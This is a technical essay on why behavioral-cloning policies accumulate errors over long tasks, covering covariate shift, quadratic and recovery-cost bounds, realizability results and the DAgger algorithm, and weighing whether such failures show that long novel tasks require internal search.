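# Compounding errors of imitation-learned policies on long, unfamiliar tasks

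## Imitation, long tasks and the question of search

Imitation learning trains a system to act by copying an expert. A computer records what the expert does in each situation, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those choices. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used a racing game in which a kart drives around a track that floats in space. They fitted a steering rule to screen images paired with a person's joystick positions. When the rule controlled the kart, the kart kept falling off the track.

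*An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft textbook chapter that retells the case, reports that the rule's errors on images held back from training were close to its errors on the training images, so by the usual test it was a good copy. But any learned rule eventually makes a small steering error. The kart then leaves the middle of the track, where the person drove nearly all the time, and the next images look unlike most of the stored ones. The rule errs more often on unfamiliar images, and the kart ends up near the edge. The person almost never drove there, so the data contain almost nothing about how to steer back.

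One explanation is that the rule was learned without examples of the edge, or anyone to correct it there. Another is that this kind of rule lacks something more basic, a way to look ahead and compare the results of steering left or right. Which explanation is right matters for an argument in AI safety that any system that does well on long, unfamiliar tasks must be searching internally for ways to reach some objective.

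### Terms

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for whatever the system observes. The kart's policy was very simple. Five times a second, it computed a weighted sum of the pixel colors in a shrunken screen image, added a constant, and used the result as the steering command. It was a reactive policy, meaning one that maps the current observation, perhaps with a short history, to an action without comparing possible futures. A very large neural network can also be reactive.

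Search means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing among them. A chess program does this in code that programmers wrote. A neural network might also learn to do it internally through training, a possibility that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behavior alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without performing any search.

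Behavioral cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict the expert's action in the states the expert visited. (A state is the situation at one moment; an observation is the part of it that reaches the system.) Write $\pi^*$ for the expert, $d_{\pi^*}$ for the distribution of states the expert visits, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ for the penalty when policy $\pi$ departs from the expert in state $s$. Cloning picks

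$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

Once the cloned policy acts, though, the states it reaches follow their own distribution, $d_{\hat{\pi}}$, and it makes errors there. Its performance in use depends on its expected loss over these states, $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat{\pi}}}[\ell(s,\hat{\pi})]$, which cloning never measures. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes covariate shift as the difference between the expert's state distribution, which the training data comes from, and the learner's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists what starts the drift: a network too small to reproduce the expert's choices, demonstrations that miss some variations of the task, noisy sensors, delayed controls, and randomness in the environment.

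The horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions in one attempt at a task. A lap in the kart game takes roughly 1,000 decisions. Errors compound when total error grows faster than linearly with $T$ because early mistakes make later ones more likely or more serious.

Long tasks are hard even when errors don't compound. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of its decisions, independently each time. On average, it makes one mistake in 100 decisions and ten in 1,000, so the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the task's length. Its chance of making no mistakes is about 37% over 100 decisions and about 0.004% over 1,000. If a single mistake ruins the task, these are also its success rates. A lower success rate on longer tasks therefore does not by itself show that errors compound.

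### The argument from novelty

The novelty argument has three premises.

1. Long tasks are almost always new as sequences. With ten options at each decision, a task of only 20 decisions allows $10^{20}$ sequences of actions, and no training set covers more than a sliver of them.
2. Learned reactions work only for what training covered, so a purely reactive policy will fail on a sequence that training did not contain.
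3. The only other way to act well on a new sequence is to search, that is, to work out at the time what each option would lead to.

The conclusion is that a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks must be searching, either through outside code or within the network itself.

Hubinger and colleagues make most of the case for the third premise. They argue that training can tune a system's responses in advance, but those responses have to work for every instance of the task that may arise. A system that searches only has to find a good action for the current instance, and it can do so immediately, whereas training can correct a bad response only after the system has made it. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the strongest chess and Go programs they considered in 2019 searched through moves as they played. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a small formal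 model in which run-time search helps more as the number of distinct instances grows. It discusses new instances but not task length, so extending its argument to long sequences is an additional step that relies on the first premise.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a forum post by So8res (2023), focuses on task length. It gives novel large-scale engineering projects and long book series as examples of what AI systems of the time did badly. The post links skill at such tasks to wanting things "in the behaviorist sense", which is a claim about how a system behaves. The novelty argument also makes a claim about the system's internal mechanisms.

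The failures of cloned policies fit the second premise, but that premise leaves open whether training must have "covered" sequences, states or the ways skills combine. A cloned policy is about as close as anyone gets to pure learned reaction, and it predicts the expert's next action well but fails over a long run. Adding more of the expert's laps does not fix the kart either, which makes the failure look like a limit of principle rather than a shortage of examples. But the added laps also stay in the middle of the track, so the policy may still lack examples from elsewhere on it.

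### Three kinds of novelty

The first kind of novelty is a new sequence of familiar states. Suppose a walker on a grid of 100 squares is heading for one marked square over ice that sometimes sends a step the wrong way. Fifty steps can unfold in up to $4^{50}$ ways, about $10^{30}$, so practically every long run is new. A table with one arrow per square still gets the walker to the marked square, because it has an entry for every square the ice might send the walker to. The walker follows the arrow at each step without comparing possible futures. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, but the number of states need not grow at all, and a reactive policy needs coverage of the states rather than the sequences. For this kind of novelty, the first premise of the argument is true and the second is false.

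The grid example works because the current square contains everything relevant to the next step, but observations often contain less. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes a learned controller that flew between tree trunks in a forest nearly as well as a human pilot. It tended to fail by dodging a tree, losing sight of it, and then hitting it sideways while avoiding the next one. The past mattered because the current image no longer showed the first tree. *An Invitation to Imitation* proposes adding memory. A reactive policy with a suitable history could have that memory without comparing possible futures.

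The kart at the edge of the track is in a state that its training data didn't cover. The same problem arose in Super Mario Bros., the second game that Ross and colleagues used, where the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from well before the obstacle, so the data contained no example of what to do when standing right next to it. Longer tasks give a policy more chances to reach such states, where its actions may be arbitrary because training never shaped them. Labeling these states with the correct actions would supply the missing examples. Search is not a sure remedy, because it depends on predicting outcomes, and a predictor learned from the same narrow data may be no more reliable in these states than the policy is.

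A task can also be a novel composition, made of familiar parts in an order or combination absent from training. Suppose a one-armed robot has learned to pick up a cup, put one down and open a drawer. If it is holding a cup and is asked to put it in a closed drawer, it must first put the cup down, open the drawer and pick the cup up again, but no demonstration showed those steps in sequence.

Some compositions of skills are easier than they look. If the instruction spells out the steps, and each skill leaves the robot where the next one began in training, the task is only a new sequence of familiar states. If opening the drawer leaves the arm in an odd posture, the transition to the next skill is a new state, and the policy needs training data for it. The remaining difficulty is choosing the order of the steps. Looking ahead can help most here, because a wrong choice early on may have no visible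 effect until several steps later. Even so, a policy trained on many different combinations might learn a general rule, such as freeing the hand before opening anything, and apply it without weighing alternatives. The novelty argument therefore works only if its second premise holds for compositions, and counting sequences does not establish that.

### Two diagnoses and their predictions

*An Invitation to Imitation* includes both explanations as separate ways in which imitation differs from ordinary supervised learning: the learner's actions change what it observes next, and many tasks require planning far into the future.

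If the policy fails because it lacks data or feedback, then the same reactive policy, with the same inputs and no added computation per decision, should succeed once it has trained on the states it reaches. More demonstrations of the original kind should help little. The direct way to train the policy on those states is to let it act, have the expert label the states it reaches, add them to the data and retrain. Ross and colleagues call their version of this method Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger.

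Someone who can guess where a policy will go wrong can supply training examples from those situations without running the policy to get feedback. *An Invitation to Imitation* credits the self-driving pioneer Dean Pomerleau with generating synthetic data for a similar purpose. When nobody can guess where the errors will occur, someone has to run the policy to find out which examples it needs.

If the failures come from a lack of search, they should persist after such training and shrink when the system compares possible futures before acting. The chapter's example is Crusher, a robot that crossed rough country with waypoints from half a kilometer to ten kilometers apart. Its software used sensor readings to map how undesirable each patch of ground would be to cross, computed the path to the goal with the lowest total score, drove a short piece of it and planned again. In this design, imitation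 learns the scores from a human driver, while the planner chooses the route. The chapter says it is hard to imagine a simple supervised method doing the same job. That may well be right, but it is a judgment. A test would have to give a reactive controller corrections along its own routes before comparing it with the planner.

A lack of search should also show up during training. If the expert's choices depend on a long look-ahead that no policy in the learner's class can reproduce, the learner's actions will keep differing from the expert's labels even in states it has trained on. The cloned kart's actions instead closely match the expert's in states the expert visited, and it has trouble in other states.

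If a reactive policy succeeds after corrections, with no extra computation per decision, then the task did not require search at the moment of acting. Continued failure is weaker evidence that search is needed, because the network may be too small, lack memory, or need more corrections than it got. An improvement from adding search is also ambiguous, since search usually comes with a simulator or some other model of the world, which gives the system information that the reactive policy never had.

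Both diagnoses can apply to the same system. The robot with the cup may fumble the drawer from an odd posture, which corrections would fix, and it may also try the steps in the wrong order, which might require look-ahead to fix.

In the Super Mario Bros. experiments of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), the labels came from a planning algorithm that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what future actions would do. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) had already used a near-optimal planner as the teacher for that game. The learner in the 2011 paper was a set of four linear classifiers, one for each button, and it did not compare possible actions before choosing one. The expert did the searching during training, and the learned policy kept only the results.

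Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction between effort during training and effort at run time, and their worry about learned objectives concerns trained systems that themselves search. A reactive policy that succeeds after learning from a planner's labels is therefore evidence against the novelty argument's conclusion, although the planner had to search before the policy could learn. The distinction is harder to make with human experts, because a person who corrects a kart at the edge of a track may be thinking ahead or acting from habit, and the recorded joystick position is the same in both cases.

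## Theorems on how fast errors grow with the length of the task

A policy's error rate on the expert's states is easy to measure, but the total loss over a whole attempt at the task is what matters in use. Several theorems relate the two. They give different rates for how fast the loss grows with the horizon, mostly because they take different things as given: an error rate, a number of demonstrations, or a learner that can copy the expert exactly.

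### The quadratic bound

Suppose every decision costs between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ decisions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in a state taken at random from the expert's own runs. Ross and Bagnell proved that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

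The proof is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. The main step of the version here, counting errors per run instead of per decision, comes from Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

1. Let the expert make the decisions, and at each one check whether the cloned policy would have chosen differently. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the chance of a disagreement at decision $t$. The average of these chances is $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
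2. The chance of at least one disagreement in the whole run is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $T\varepsilon$.
3. Now let the cloned policy make the decisions, with the same luck in the environment. Its run is identical to the expert's until the first disagreement, so the chance that it ever departs from the expert is again at most $T\varepsilon$.
4. A run with no departure costs the same as the expert's. A run with a departure costs at most $T$ more, because no decision costs more than 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$.

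One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other comes from the number of decisions that can go wrong as a result. The proof assumes nothing about what the policy does after its first mistake, so the bound has to cover the case where every later decision is wrong.

A cloned policy's cost can grow with the square of the task length $T$. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$, and three states are enough to build one. The task begins in a start state. The right action there leads to a safe state for the rest of the run, while the wrong action costs 1 and leads to a bad state where every later decision also costs 1. Suppose the policy chooses wrongly at the start with probability $\varepsilon T$ and never errs in the safe state. The expert spends one of its $T$ steps in the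 start state, so the policy's average error over the expert's states is $\varepsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the policy has a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 100, so its expected cost is 10, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$.

Ross and colleagues report another example, by Kääriäinen (2006), about predicting a sequence one item at a time. In training the learner sees the correct previous item, and it gets the next one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. At test time it sees its own previous prediction instead. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ items can then be as high as

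$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

A simple model reproduces this formula. Suppose the items are 0s and 1s and the rule is to repeat the previous item. After the learner writes a wrong item, following the rule repeats the mistake, and only another slip corrects it. If $p_t$ is the chance that item $t$ is wrong, then $p_t = (1-\varepsilon)p_{t-1} + \varepsilon(1-p_{t-1})$, with $p_0 = 0$. Summing $p_1$ through $p_T$ gives the formula. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the numbers are as follows.

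| Horizon $T$ | Mistakes if errors did not propagate ($T\varepsilon$) | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Most that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 10,000 |

At $T = 100$, an error rate of one in a thousand produces 47 times as many mistakes as it would if no error led to others. The total is still only about half the bound, because mistakes begin at random times, and one that begins halfway through the task can spoil only the remaining half. In the three-state example, mistakes always begin at the first decision, so they can spoil the whole task.

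The growth is quadratic only while $T\varepsilon$ is small. When $T$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, here 1,000, the bound equals $T$, the largest loss any policy could incur, so the bound is uninformative for longer tasks. Kääriäinen's total also stops growing quadratically, and over very long sequences its growth settles at one new mistake for every two items.

*An Invitation to Imitation* recommends reading $T$ as an effective horizon that reflects how long one mistake can propagate, rather than as the literal number of decisions. In *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, Xu, Li and Yu (2019) proved a matching result for tasks with no fixed end, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives each later reward less weight than the one before. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which serves as the horizon, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100. Their bound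 grows with the square of this horizon. One factor arises because differences in the choice of action push the learner's states away from the expert's, by up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference in action. The other comes from adding up the rewards over time, which multiplies the gap by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### Recovery cost

A policy that errs on its own states as rarely as $\varepsilon$ is in a better position than a policy that errs that rarely on the expert's states. Ross and colleagues proved a bound for this case, and it depends on the recovery cost $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. In symbols, write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert make all remaining decisions. Then $Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$ for every action and for every state the policy can reach.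 If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares a series of mixed drivers. Let $\pi_k$ be the driver that follows the learned policy for the first $k$ decisions and then hands over to the expert. So $\pi_0$ is the expert and $\pi_T$ is the learned policy, and the gap between their costs is the sum of the gaps between neighbors:

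$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_k) - J(\pi_{k-1})\right].$$

The drivers $\pi_k$ and $\pi_{k-1}$ both follow the learned policy for the first $k-1$ decisions, so they reach the same state. At decision $k$, one follows the learned policy and the other follows the expert, and both follow the expert afterward. Their costs are equal if the two actions at decision $k$ agree, and differ by at most $u$ otherwise. Each term is therefore at most $u$ times the learned policy's chance of an error at decision $k$, and these chances add up to $T\varepsilon$.

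The value of $u$ depends on the task and the expert. If a kart swerves and a person can bring it back to the middle of the track within five decisions, the swerve adds at most about 5 to the cost, however long the lap is. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.5. More generally, according to Ross and colleagues, $u$ stays constant as $T$ grows if the expert returns within a few steps to the kinds of states it would have been in without the mistake. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, because no disagreements occur after the expert takes over.

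The expert cannot undo some mistakes. In the three-state example, the bad state has no exit, so a wrong first action adds $T$ to the total cost even if the expert takes over at the next step. Then $u = T$, and $uT\varepsilon$ becomes $T^2\varepsilon$ again. Training on the policy's own states has no advantage over cloning in this worst case, because no action the expert could recommend in the bad state helps.

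The bound also doesn't guarantee that any policy achieves a small error on its own states. Ross and Bagnell's forward training aims for this by training a separate policy for each decision, in order. The policy for decision $t$ learns from the expert's actions in the states that the earlier policies lead to. Every policy therefore trains on the kind of states it will encounter, but a task of 1,000 decisions needs 1,000 policies. DAgger achieves a similar guarantee with a single policy. But that policy has to cover the recovery states as well as the expert's usual states, and if it is too simple to learn both, its $\varepsilon$ may be larger than the cloned policy's.

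### How many demonstrations any learner needs

Both bounds take the error rate as given. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked instead how well any learner can do with $n$ demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell's example doesn't settle this question, because it shows only that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can do very badly. Cloning would not produce that policy, since a single demonstration shows the right action in the start state. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning performs as well as the expert on this example.

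They studied tasks with a finite number of states $|S|$, in which the expert may follow a different rule at every time step. A learner that copies the expert wherever the $n$ demonstrations show its action has an error rate of about $|S|/n$, so the quadratic bound gives an extra cost of about $|S|T^2/n$. Doubling the length of the task then requires four times as many demonstrations for the same extra cost. Their main theorem is that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it acts in the environment for $n$ attempts and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches.

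*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains where the quadratic term comes from. At each time step, the learner has a chance of about $|S|/n$ of being in a state for which it has never seen the expert's action, so it has to guess. In the worst-case task, a wrong guess is irreversible. The chance that the learner has gone wrong by time $t$ is therefore about $|S|t/n$, and adding this up over all $T$ steps gives $|S|T^2/n$. Letting the learner ask the expert during its own attempts doesn't help, because some states are so rare that it may not meet them in $n$ attempts either.

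Expert corrections therefore don't always slow the growth of errors. This result is consistent with the $uT\varepsilon$ bound, because the recovery cost $u$ is about as large as $T$ in the worst case.

Knowing the dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one state to each other state, does help. In the 2020 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues gave an algorithm that uses the dynamics and copies the expert exactly in the states that the demonstrations cover. In other states, it chooses actions that make the learner's overall visits to states and actions resemble its best estimate of the expert's. The learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about $|S|T^{3/2}/n$, so a task four times as long needs eight times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound, instead of sixteen. The 2021 paper proved that no algorithm can improve on the power $3/2$ in general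 once a task has three or more states. It also showed that the shortfall can be made independent of $T$ in tasks with three states, a reward only at the end and an expert whose behavior is optimal for that reward.

The 2021 paper attributes the gain to "long-range planning". If a car has left the road, a learner that knows how the controls move the car can work out how to return, even though no demonstration started from the roadside. This is the closest these theorems come to the idea that long tasks require looking ahead. But the algorithm plans only while it computes the policy, which is a table that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state and time step. When the learner acts, it follows the table without comparing alternatives.

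### Growth when the learner can copy the expert exactly

Foster and colleagues proved a much more favorable result for cloning. They assume the expert is realizable, meaning that some policy in the learner's class reproduces its behavior exactly. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which is $\log(1/p)$ when the policy gives probability $p$ to the expert's action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

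Let $R$ be the range of the total cost of one run, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the learner's class, and $\delta$ a small chance that the demonstrations are unrepresentative. For a deterministic expert, the cloned policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $T$ can enter this formula only through $R$ or $|\Pi|$. If the cost of a run is 1 for failure and 0 for success, $R$ is 1 whatever the length of the run. If each decision can add a cost of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the growth is linear. The size of the policy class, $|\Pi|$, doesn't depend on $T$ when a policy uses one rule for all time steps, as a neural network with the same weights throughout does. If each time step has a separate rule, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$ and adds another factor of $T$.

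Foster and colleagues' formula agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' $T^2$ result, because the tasks in that result have separate rules at every step and a cost at every decision.

For the walker on a grid of 100 squares with four moves, the class of all tables with one arrow per square contains $4^{100}$ policies, a number whose logarithm is about 139. If the penalty for failing to reach the marked square is 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, then according to the formula about 11,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the learner's success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether the walk lasts 50 steps or 5,000. This number depends on how many squares there are, not on how many walks are possible, which is what the novelty argument counts.

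The proof uses the fact that the log losses in one demonstration add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Training with log loss therefore fits whole runs, and a standard theorem about maximum likelihood limits how far the learner's distribution over runs can be from the expert's. Foster and colleagues use this to bound $\rho$, the chance that learner and expert disagree at least once in a run. The extra cost is at most $R\rho$, by the same reasoning as the last step of the proof of the quadratic bound.

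The older argument starts from the error per decision, so it has to multiply by $T$ to get the error per run. This is sometimes necessary, as in the three-state example, where the policy errs only at the start and its chance of an error per run is $T\varepsilon$, or 10%. But a policy that gives the right action a probability of 90% at the start would give 100 demonstrations a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. The expert's policy is also in the class and gives them a probability of 1, so training would choose it instead. The log-loss theorem describes which error rates are likely to remain after training, while the quadratic bound covers how much a given error rate can hurt performance. Foster and colleagues also show that counting errors instead of using log loss gives the same rate if the learner fits the data perfectly and the class contains only deterministic policies, but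 that result no longer holds once the fit is imperfect.

Stochastic experts, which sometimes choose differently in the same state, are harder to copy. Two copies of such an expert would disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is no longer a useful measure. If the total cost of a run has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't grow with the horizon, but the extra cost shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. If every decision can cost up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $T^2$, even when the learner only has to decide between two policies and can ask the expert for corrections. The growth is linear again if no single action raises or lowers the expected total cost by more than a constant.

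Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks, giving each learner the same architecture as its expert so that an exact copy was possible. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 decisions in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks, and in the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards to keep their range fixed. The amount by which the learner fell short of the expert hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider.

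The error did grow with the horizon in a simple driving game, though mildly, and in a task of completing strings of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer versions of these tasks requiring a more complex policy, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ larger. In support, they show that a measure of the size of the expert network's weights also grows with the horizon, particularly for the brackets. That fits the theory, but the measure is only a rough proxy for complexity.

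The theorem also changes how much we can expect expert corrections to help. For realizable experts and shared rules, Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and a recovery cost of 1 in which every learner, with or without corrections, has an extra cost of at least a constant times $T/n$. No correction method can therefore beat cloning across all such tasks. Corrections can still help a great deal in particular tasks, for reasons unrelated to length. In one of Foster and colleagues' constructions, which has only two decisions, the expert makes the first in a very complicated way, but a simple rule for the second can make up for a bad first choice. DAgger can learn this rule instead of the complicated behavior that cloning has to learn.

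### Three regimes

*An Invitation to Imitation* describes realizability as far too strict a condition in general. A policy can fail it because its network is too small, because it sees less than the expert does, or because training stops short of the best fit. The quadratic bound then applies again. Foster and colleagues note that if the best policy in the class still errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's decisions, cloning by counting errors can have an extra cost of about $RT\varepsilon$. This equals $T^2\varepsilon$ when every decision can cost up to 1, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

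Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, sort imitation problems by whether the expert is realizable and by which states the expert visits. Their example is a drone that learns to fly through a forest. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the policy rather than from a small sample.

In the easy regime the expert is realizable, so with enough data the error rate falls to zero and no errors remain to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on the benchmarks researchers used to compare imitation methods. They concluded that these benchmarks belonged to the easy regime and missed the difficulties of real driving.

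In the hard regime, the expert is not realizable and never visits some of the states that the learner reaches. The data therefore don't show how to recover from those states, and Spencer and colleagues think the learner has to consult the expert repeatedly. The kart seems to belong in this regime or very close to it, because its steering rule is very simple and it has almost no data from the edge of the track.

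Between the two lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The expert is still not realizable, but it visits every state that the learner will reach, at least occasionally. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the learner is in a state and how often the expert is. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states can then be at most $C\varepsilon$ on the learner's, because no state becomes more than $C$ times as common. Putting $C\varepsilon$ into the recovery-cost bound gives

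$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon).$$

With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 5$ and $C = 4$, cloning has an extra cost of at most 2, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound alone. Once $C$ exceeds 20, the first term is larger than the quadratic term and no longer tightens the bound.

Spencer and colleagues also propose a method for this regime that removes the dependence on $C$ under certain assumptions. It runs the learner in a simulator to find which states it reaches, then gives more weight to the demonstrations that resemble those states, without new labels from the expert. They suspect, but have not measured, that many real problems are of this type. If they are right, observing which states the policy reaches is often enough, without further feedback about what it should have done there.

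$C$ can be large even when the policy's error on the expert's states is low. In one driving example, a policy decides whether to brake, and one of its inputs is the previous action. People who are braking usually go on braking, so a policy that repeats the previous action predicts the expert's actions very well. When the policy drives, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking. Braking for no reason is therefore common when the policy drives, even though it is rare in the expert's data.

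### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines why error depends on the horizon when the policy sees only part of the state. In its experiments, the shortfall of cloned policies per decision, adjusted for how well they predicted the expert's actions, rose clearly with the horizon, while DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks with realizable experts. *To Distill or Decide?* suggests from this contrast that the policy's inability to match the expert may be a more fundamental source of compounding than a shortage of demonstrations. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the theorems, which show that the quadratic term is avoidable for a shared rule and a deterministic expert in the realizable case, but generally unavoidable outside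 that case.

Noise in the expert's feedback can also make errors grow with the length of the task. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that compares itself with noisy expert feedback on its own runs. The paper constructs a task where the true difference between learner and expert over a whole run can grow with the square root of the horizon, even when the visible difference stays the same. A mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ is hard to tell from noise, and the visible difference shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^2$, while the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is about $T\varepsilon$. Actions in this task don't affect which state comes next, so there is no covariate shift. The paper also identifies an extra condition on the policies that removes the dependence on the horizon.

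In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces and angles, errors can grow far faster than the quadratic bound suggests. A learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly, so its rate of exact disagreement may be close to 1 even when each error is tiny. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy with a small average error in the usual supervised sense can still have errors that grow as $2^T$. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the log-loss theorem does not solve this problem, because it requires the learner to be closer to the expert than is feasible in such settings.

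### New tasks and the place of search

All of these theorems assume that the policy is tested on the task that produced the demonstrations. The environment, the range of starting situations and the expert stay the same, so only the learner's behavior can change which states it meets. A new sequence of familiar states is not a problem for these theorems, as the grid calculation shows, but a novel composition is.

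The one-armed robot with the cup and the closed drawer might have an error rate of 0.001 on the demonstrations of the separate skills, and the quadratic bound would then limit its cost on tasks like them. But the instruction is part of what the robot observes, so a new instruction makes a new state even if the cup, the hand and the drawer are in familiar positions. Because the expert never visited that state, Spencer and colleagues' ratio $C$ is infinite. The robot's error rate on the combined task could be 0.001 or close to 1, and none of the theorems here can be used to derive it from the error rate on the separate skills. Evaluators could measure it by having an expert perform the new task, and the bounds would apply again, but the task would no longer be new to them.

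The theorems also don't depend on how a policy chooses its actions, including whether it uses search. They depend on how many rules the policy class, a set of rules from observations to actions, contains and whether one of them matches the expert. A planner and a lookup table that always choose the same actions have the same error rate and task performance, and the same bounds apply to both.

A need for search could still affect the bounds indirectly, through realizability. If no policy in the class can reproduce the results of the expert's look-ahead, the $uT\varepsilon$ bound still holds, but $\varepsilon$ stops falling no matter how many corrections the expert gives. Too small a network or a lack of memory has the same effect on $\varepsilon$, and the bounds don't distinguish between these causes.

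## Experiments in which the expert corrects the learner's own mistakes

Engineers ran into the problem of missing recoveries about two decades before anyone proved theorems about it. ALVINN, a three-layer neural network, steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* reports that the network took in images from a camera and a laser range finder, output a direction to drive in, and was trained on simulated pictures of roads. His *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes later techniques that let the network learn in under five minutes by watching a person drive. But five minutes of good driving, like the person's laps in the kart game, contain hardly any recoveries.

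One remedy was to create artificial examples of recoveries. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes how a program can shift and rotate camera images so that the car seems to have left the center of the lane, then pair each image with a steering command that would bring it back. It cites ALVINN as an early example. This works for lane following because simple geometry gives both the altered image and the correct command. If the car is half a meter too far left, the road appears half a meter further right, and the car should steer right. Engineers have no similar shortcut for working out where Mario will get stuck.

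Another remedy is to disturb the expert during the demonstration. The survey describes pushing the car off its path so that the driver has to correct it and the recording includes the correction. Ai, Luey and colleagues write in *I3L* (2026) that a method called DART does this by injecting noise. The recovery actions then come from the expert instead of an engineer's calculation, but someone still has to choose the noise. If it doesn't resemble the policy's own errors, the expert demonstrates recoveries from places the policy will never reach. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) estimates suitable noise from the policy's errors in a simulator, and also lets the expert demonstrate without interruption.

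### DAgger line by line

DAgger takes its examples from the policy's own runs. For a class of policies $\Pi$ and $N$ rounds, Ross and colleagues define the algorithm as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$ in $\Pi$.
2. In round $i$, form the mixed driver $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each decision it takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learned policy's action otherwise.
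3. Let the mixed driver attempt the task, and record the states it visits.
4. Have the expert give the action it would take in each of those states, whichever action the driver took.
5. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to $\mathcal{D}$, and keep the pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Train $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on all of $\mathcal{D}$ by ordinary supervised learning, then begin the next round.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the policy that performs best on validation.

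Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the expert chooses every action in the first round and $\hat\pi_2$ is a plain cloned policy. In the simplest version, $\beta_i = 0$ in all later rounds. Alternatively, $\beta_i$ can decay, for example by halving every round. Early policies make many mistakes, and occasional actions by the expert keep them from straying as far into states that better policies will never reach.

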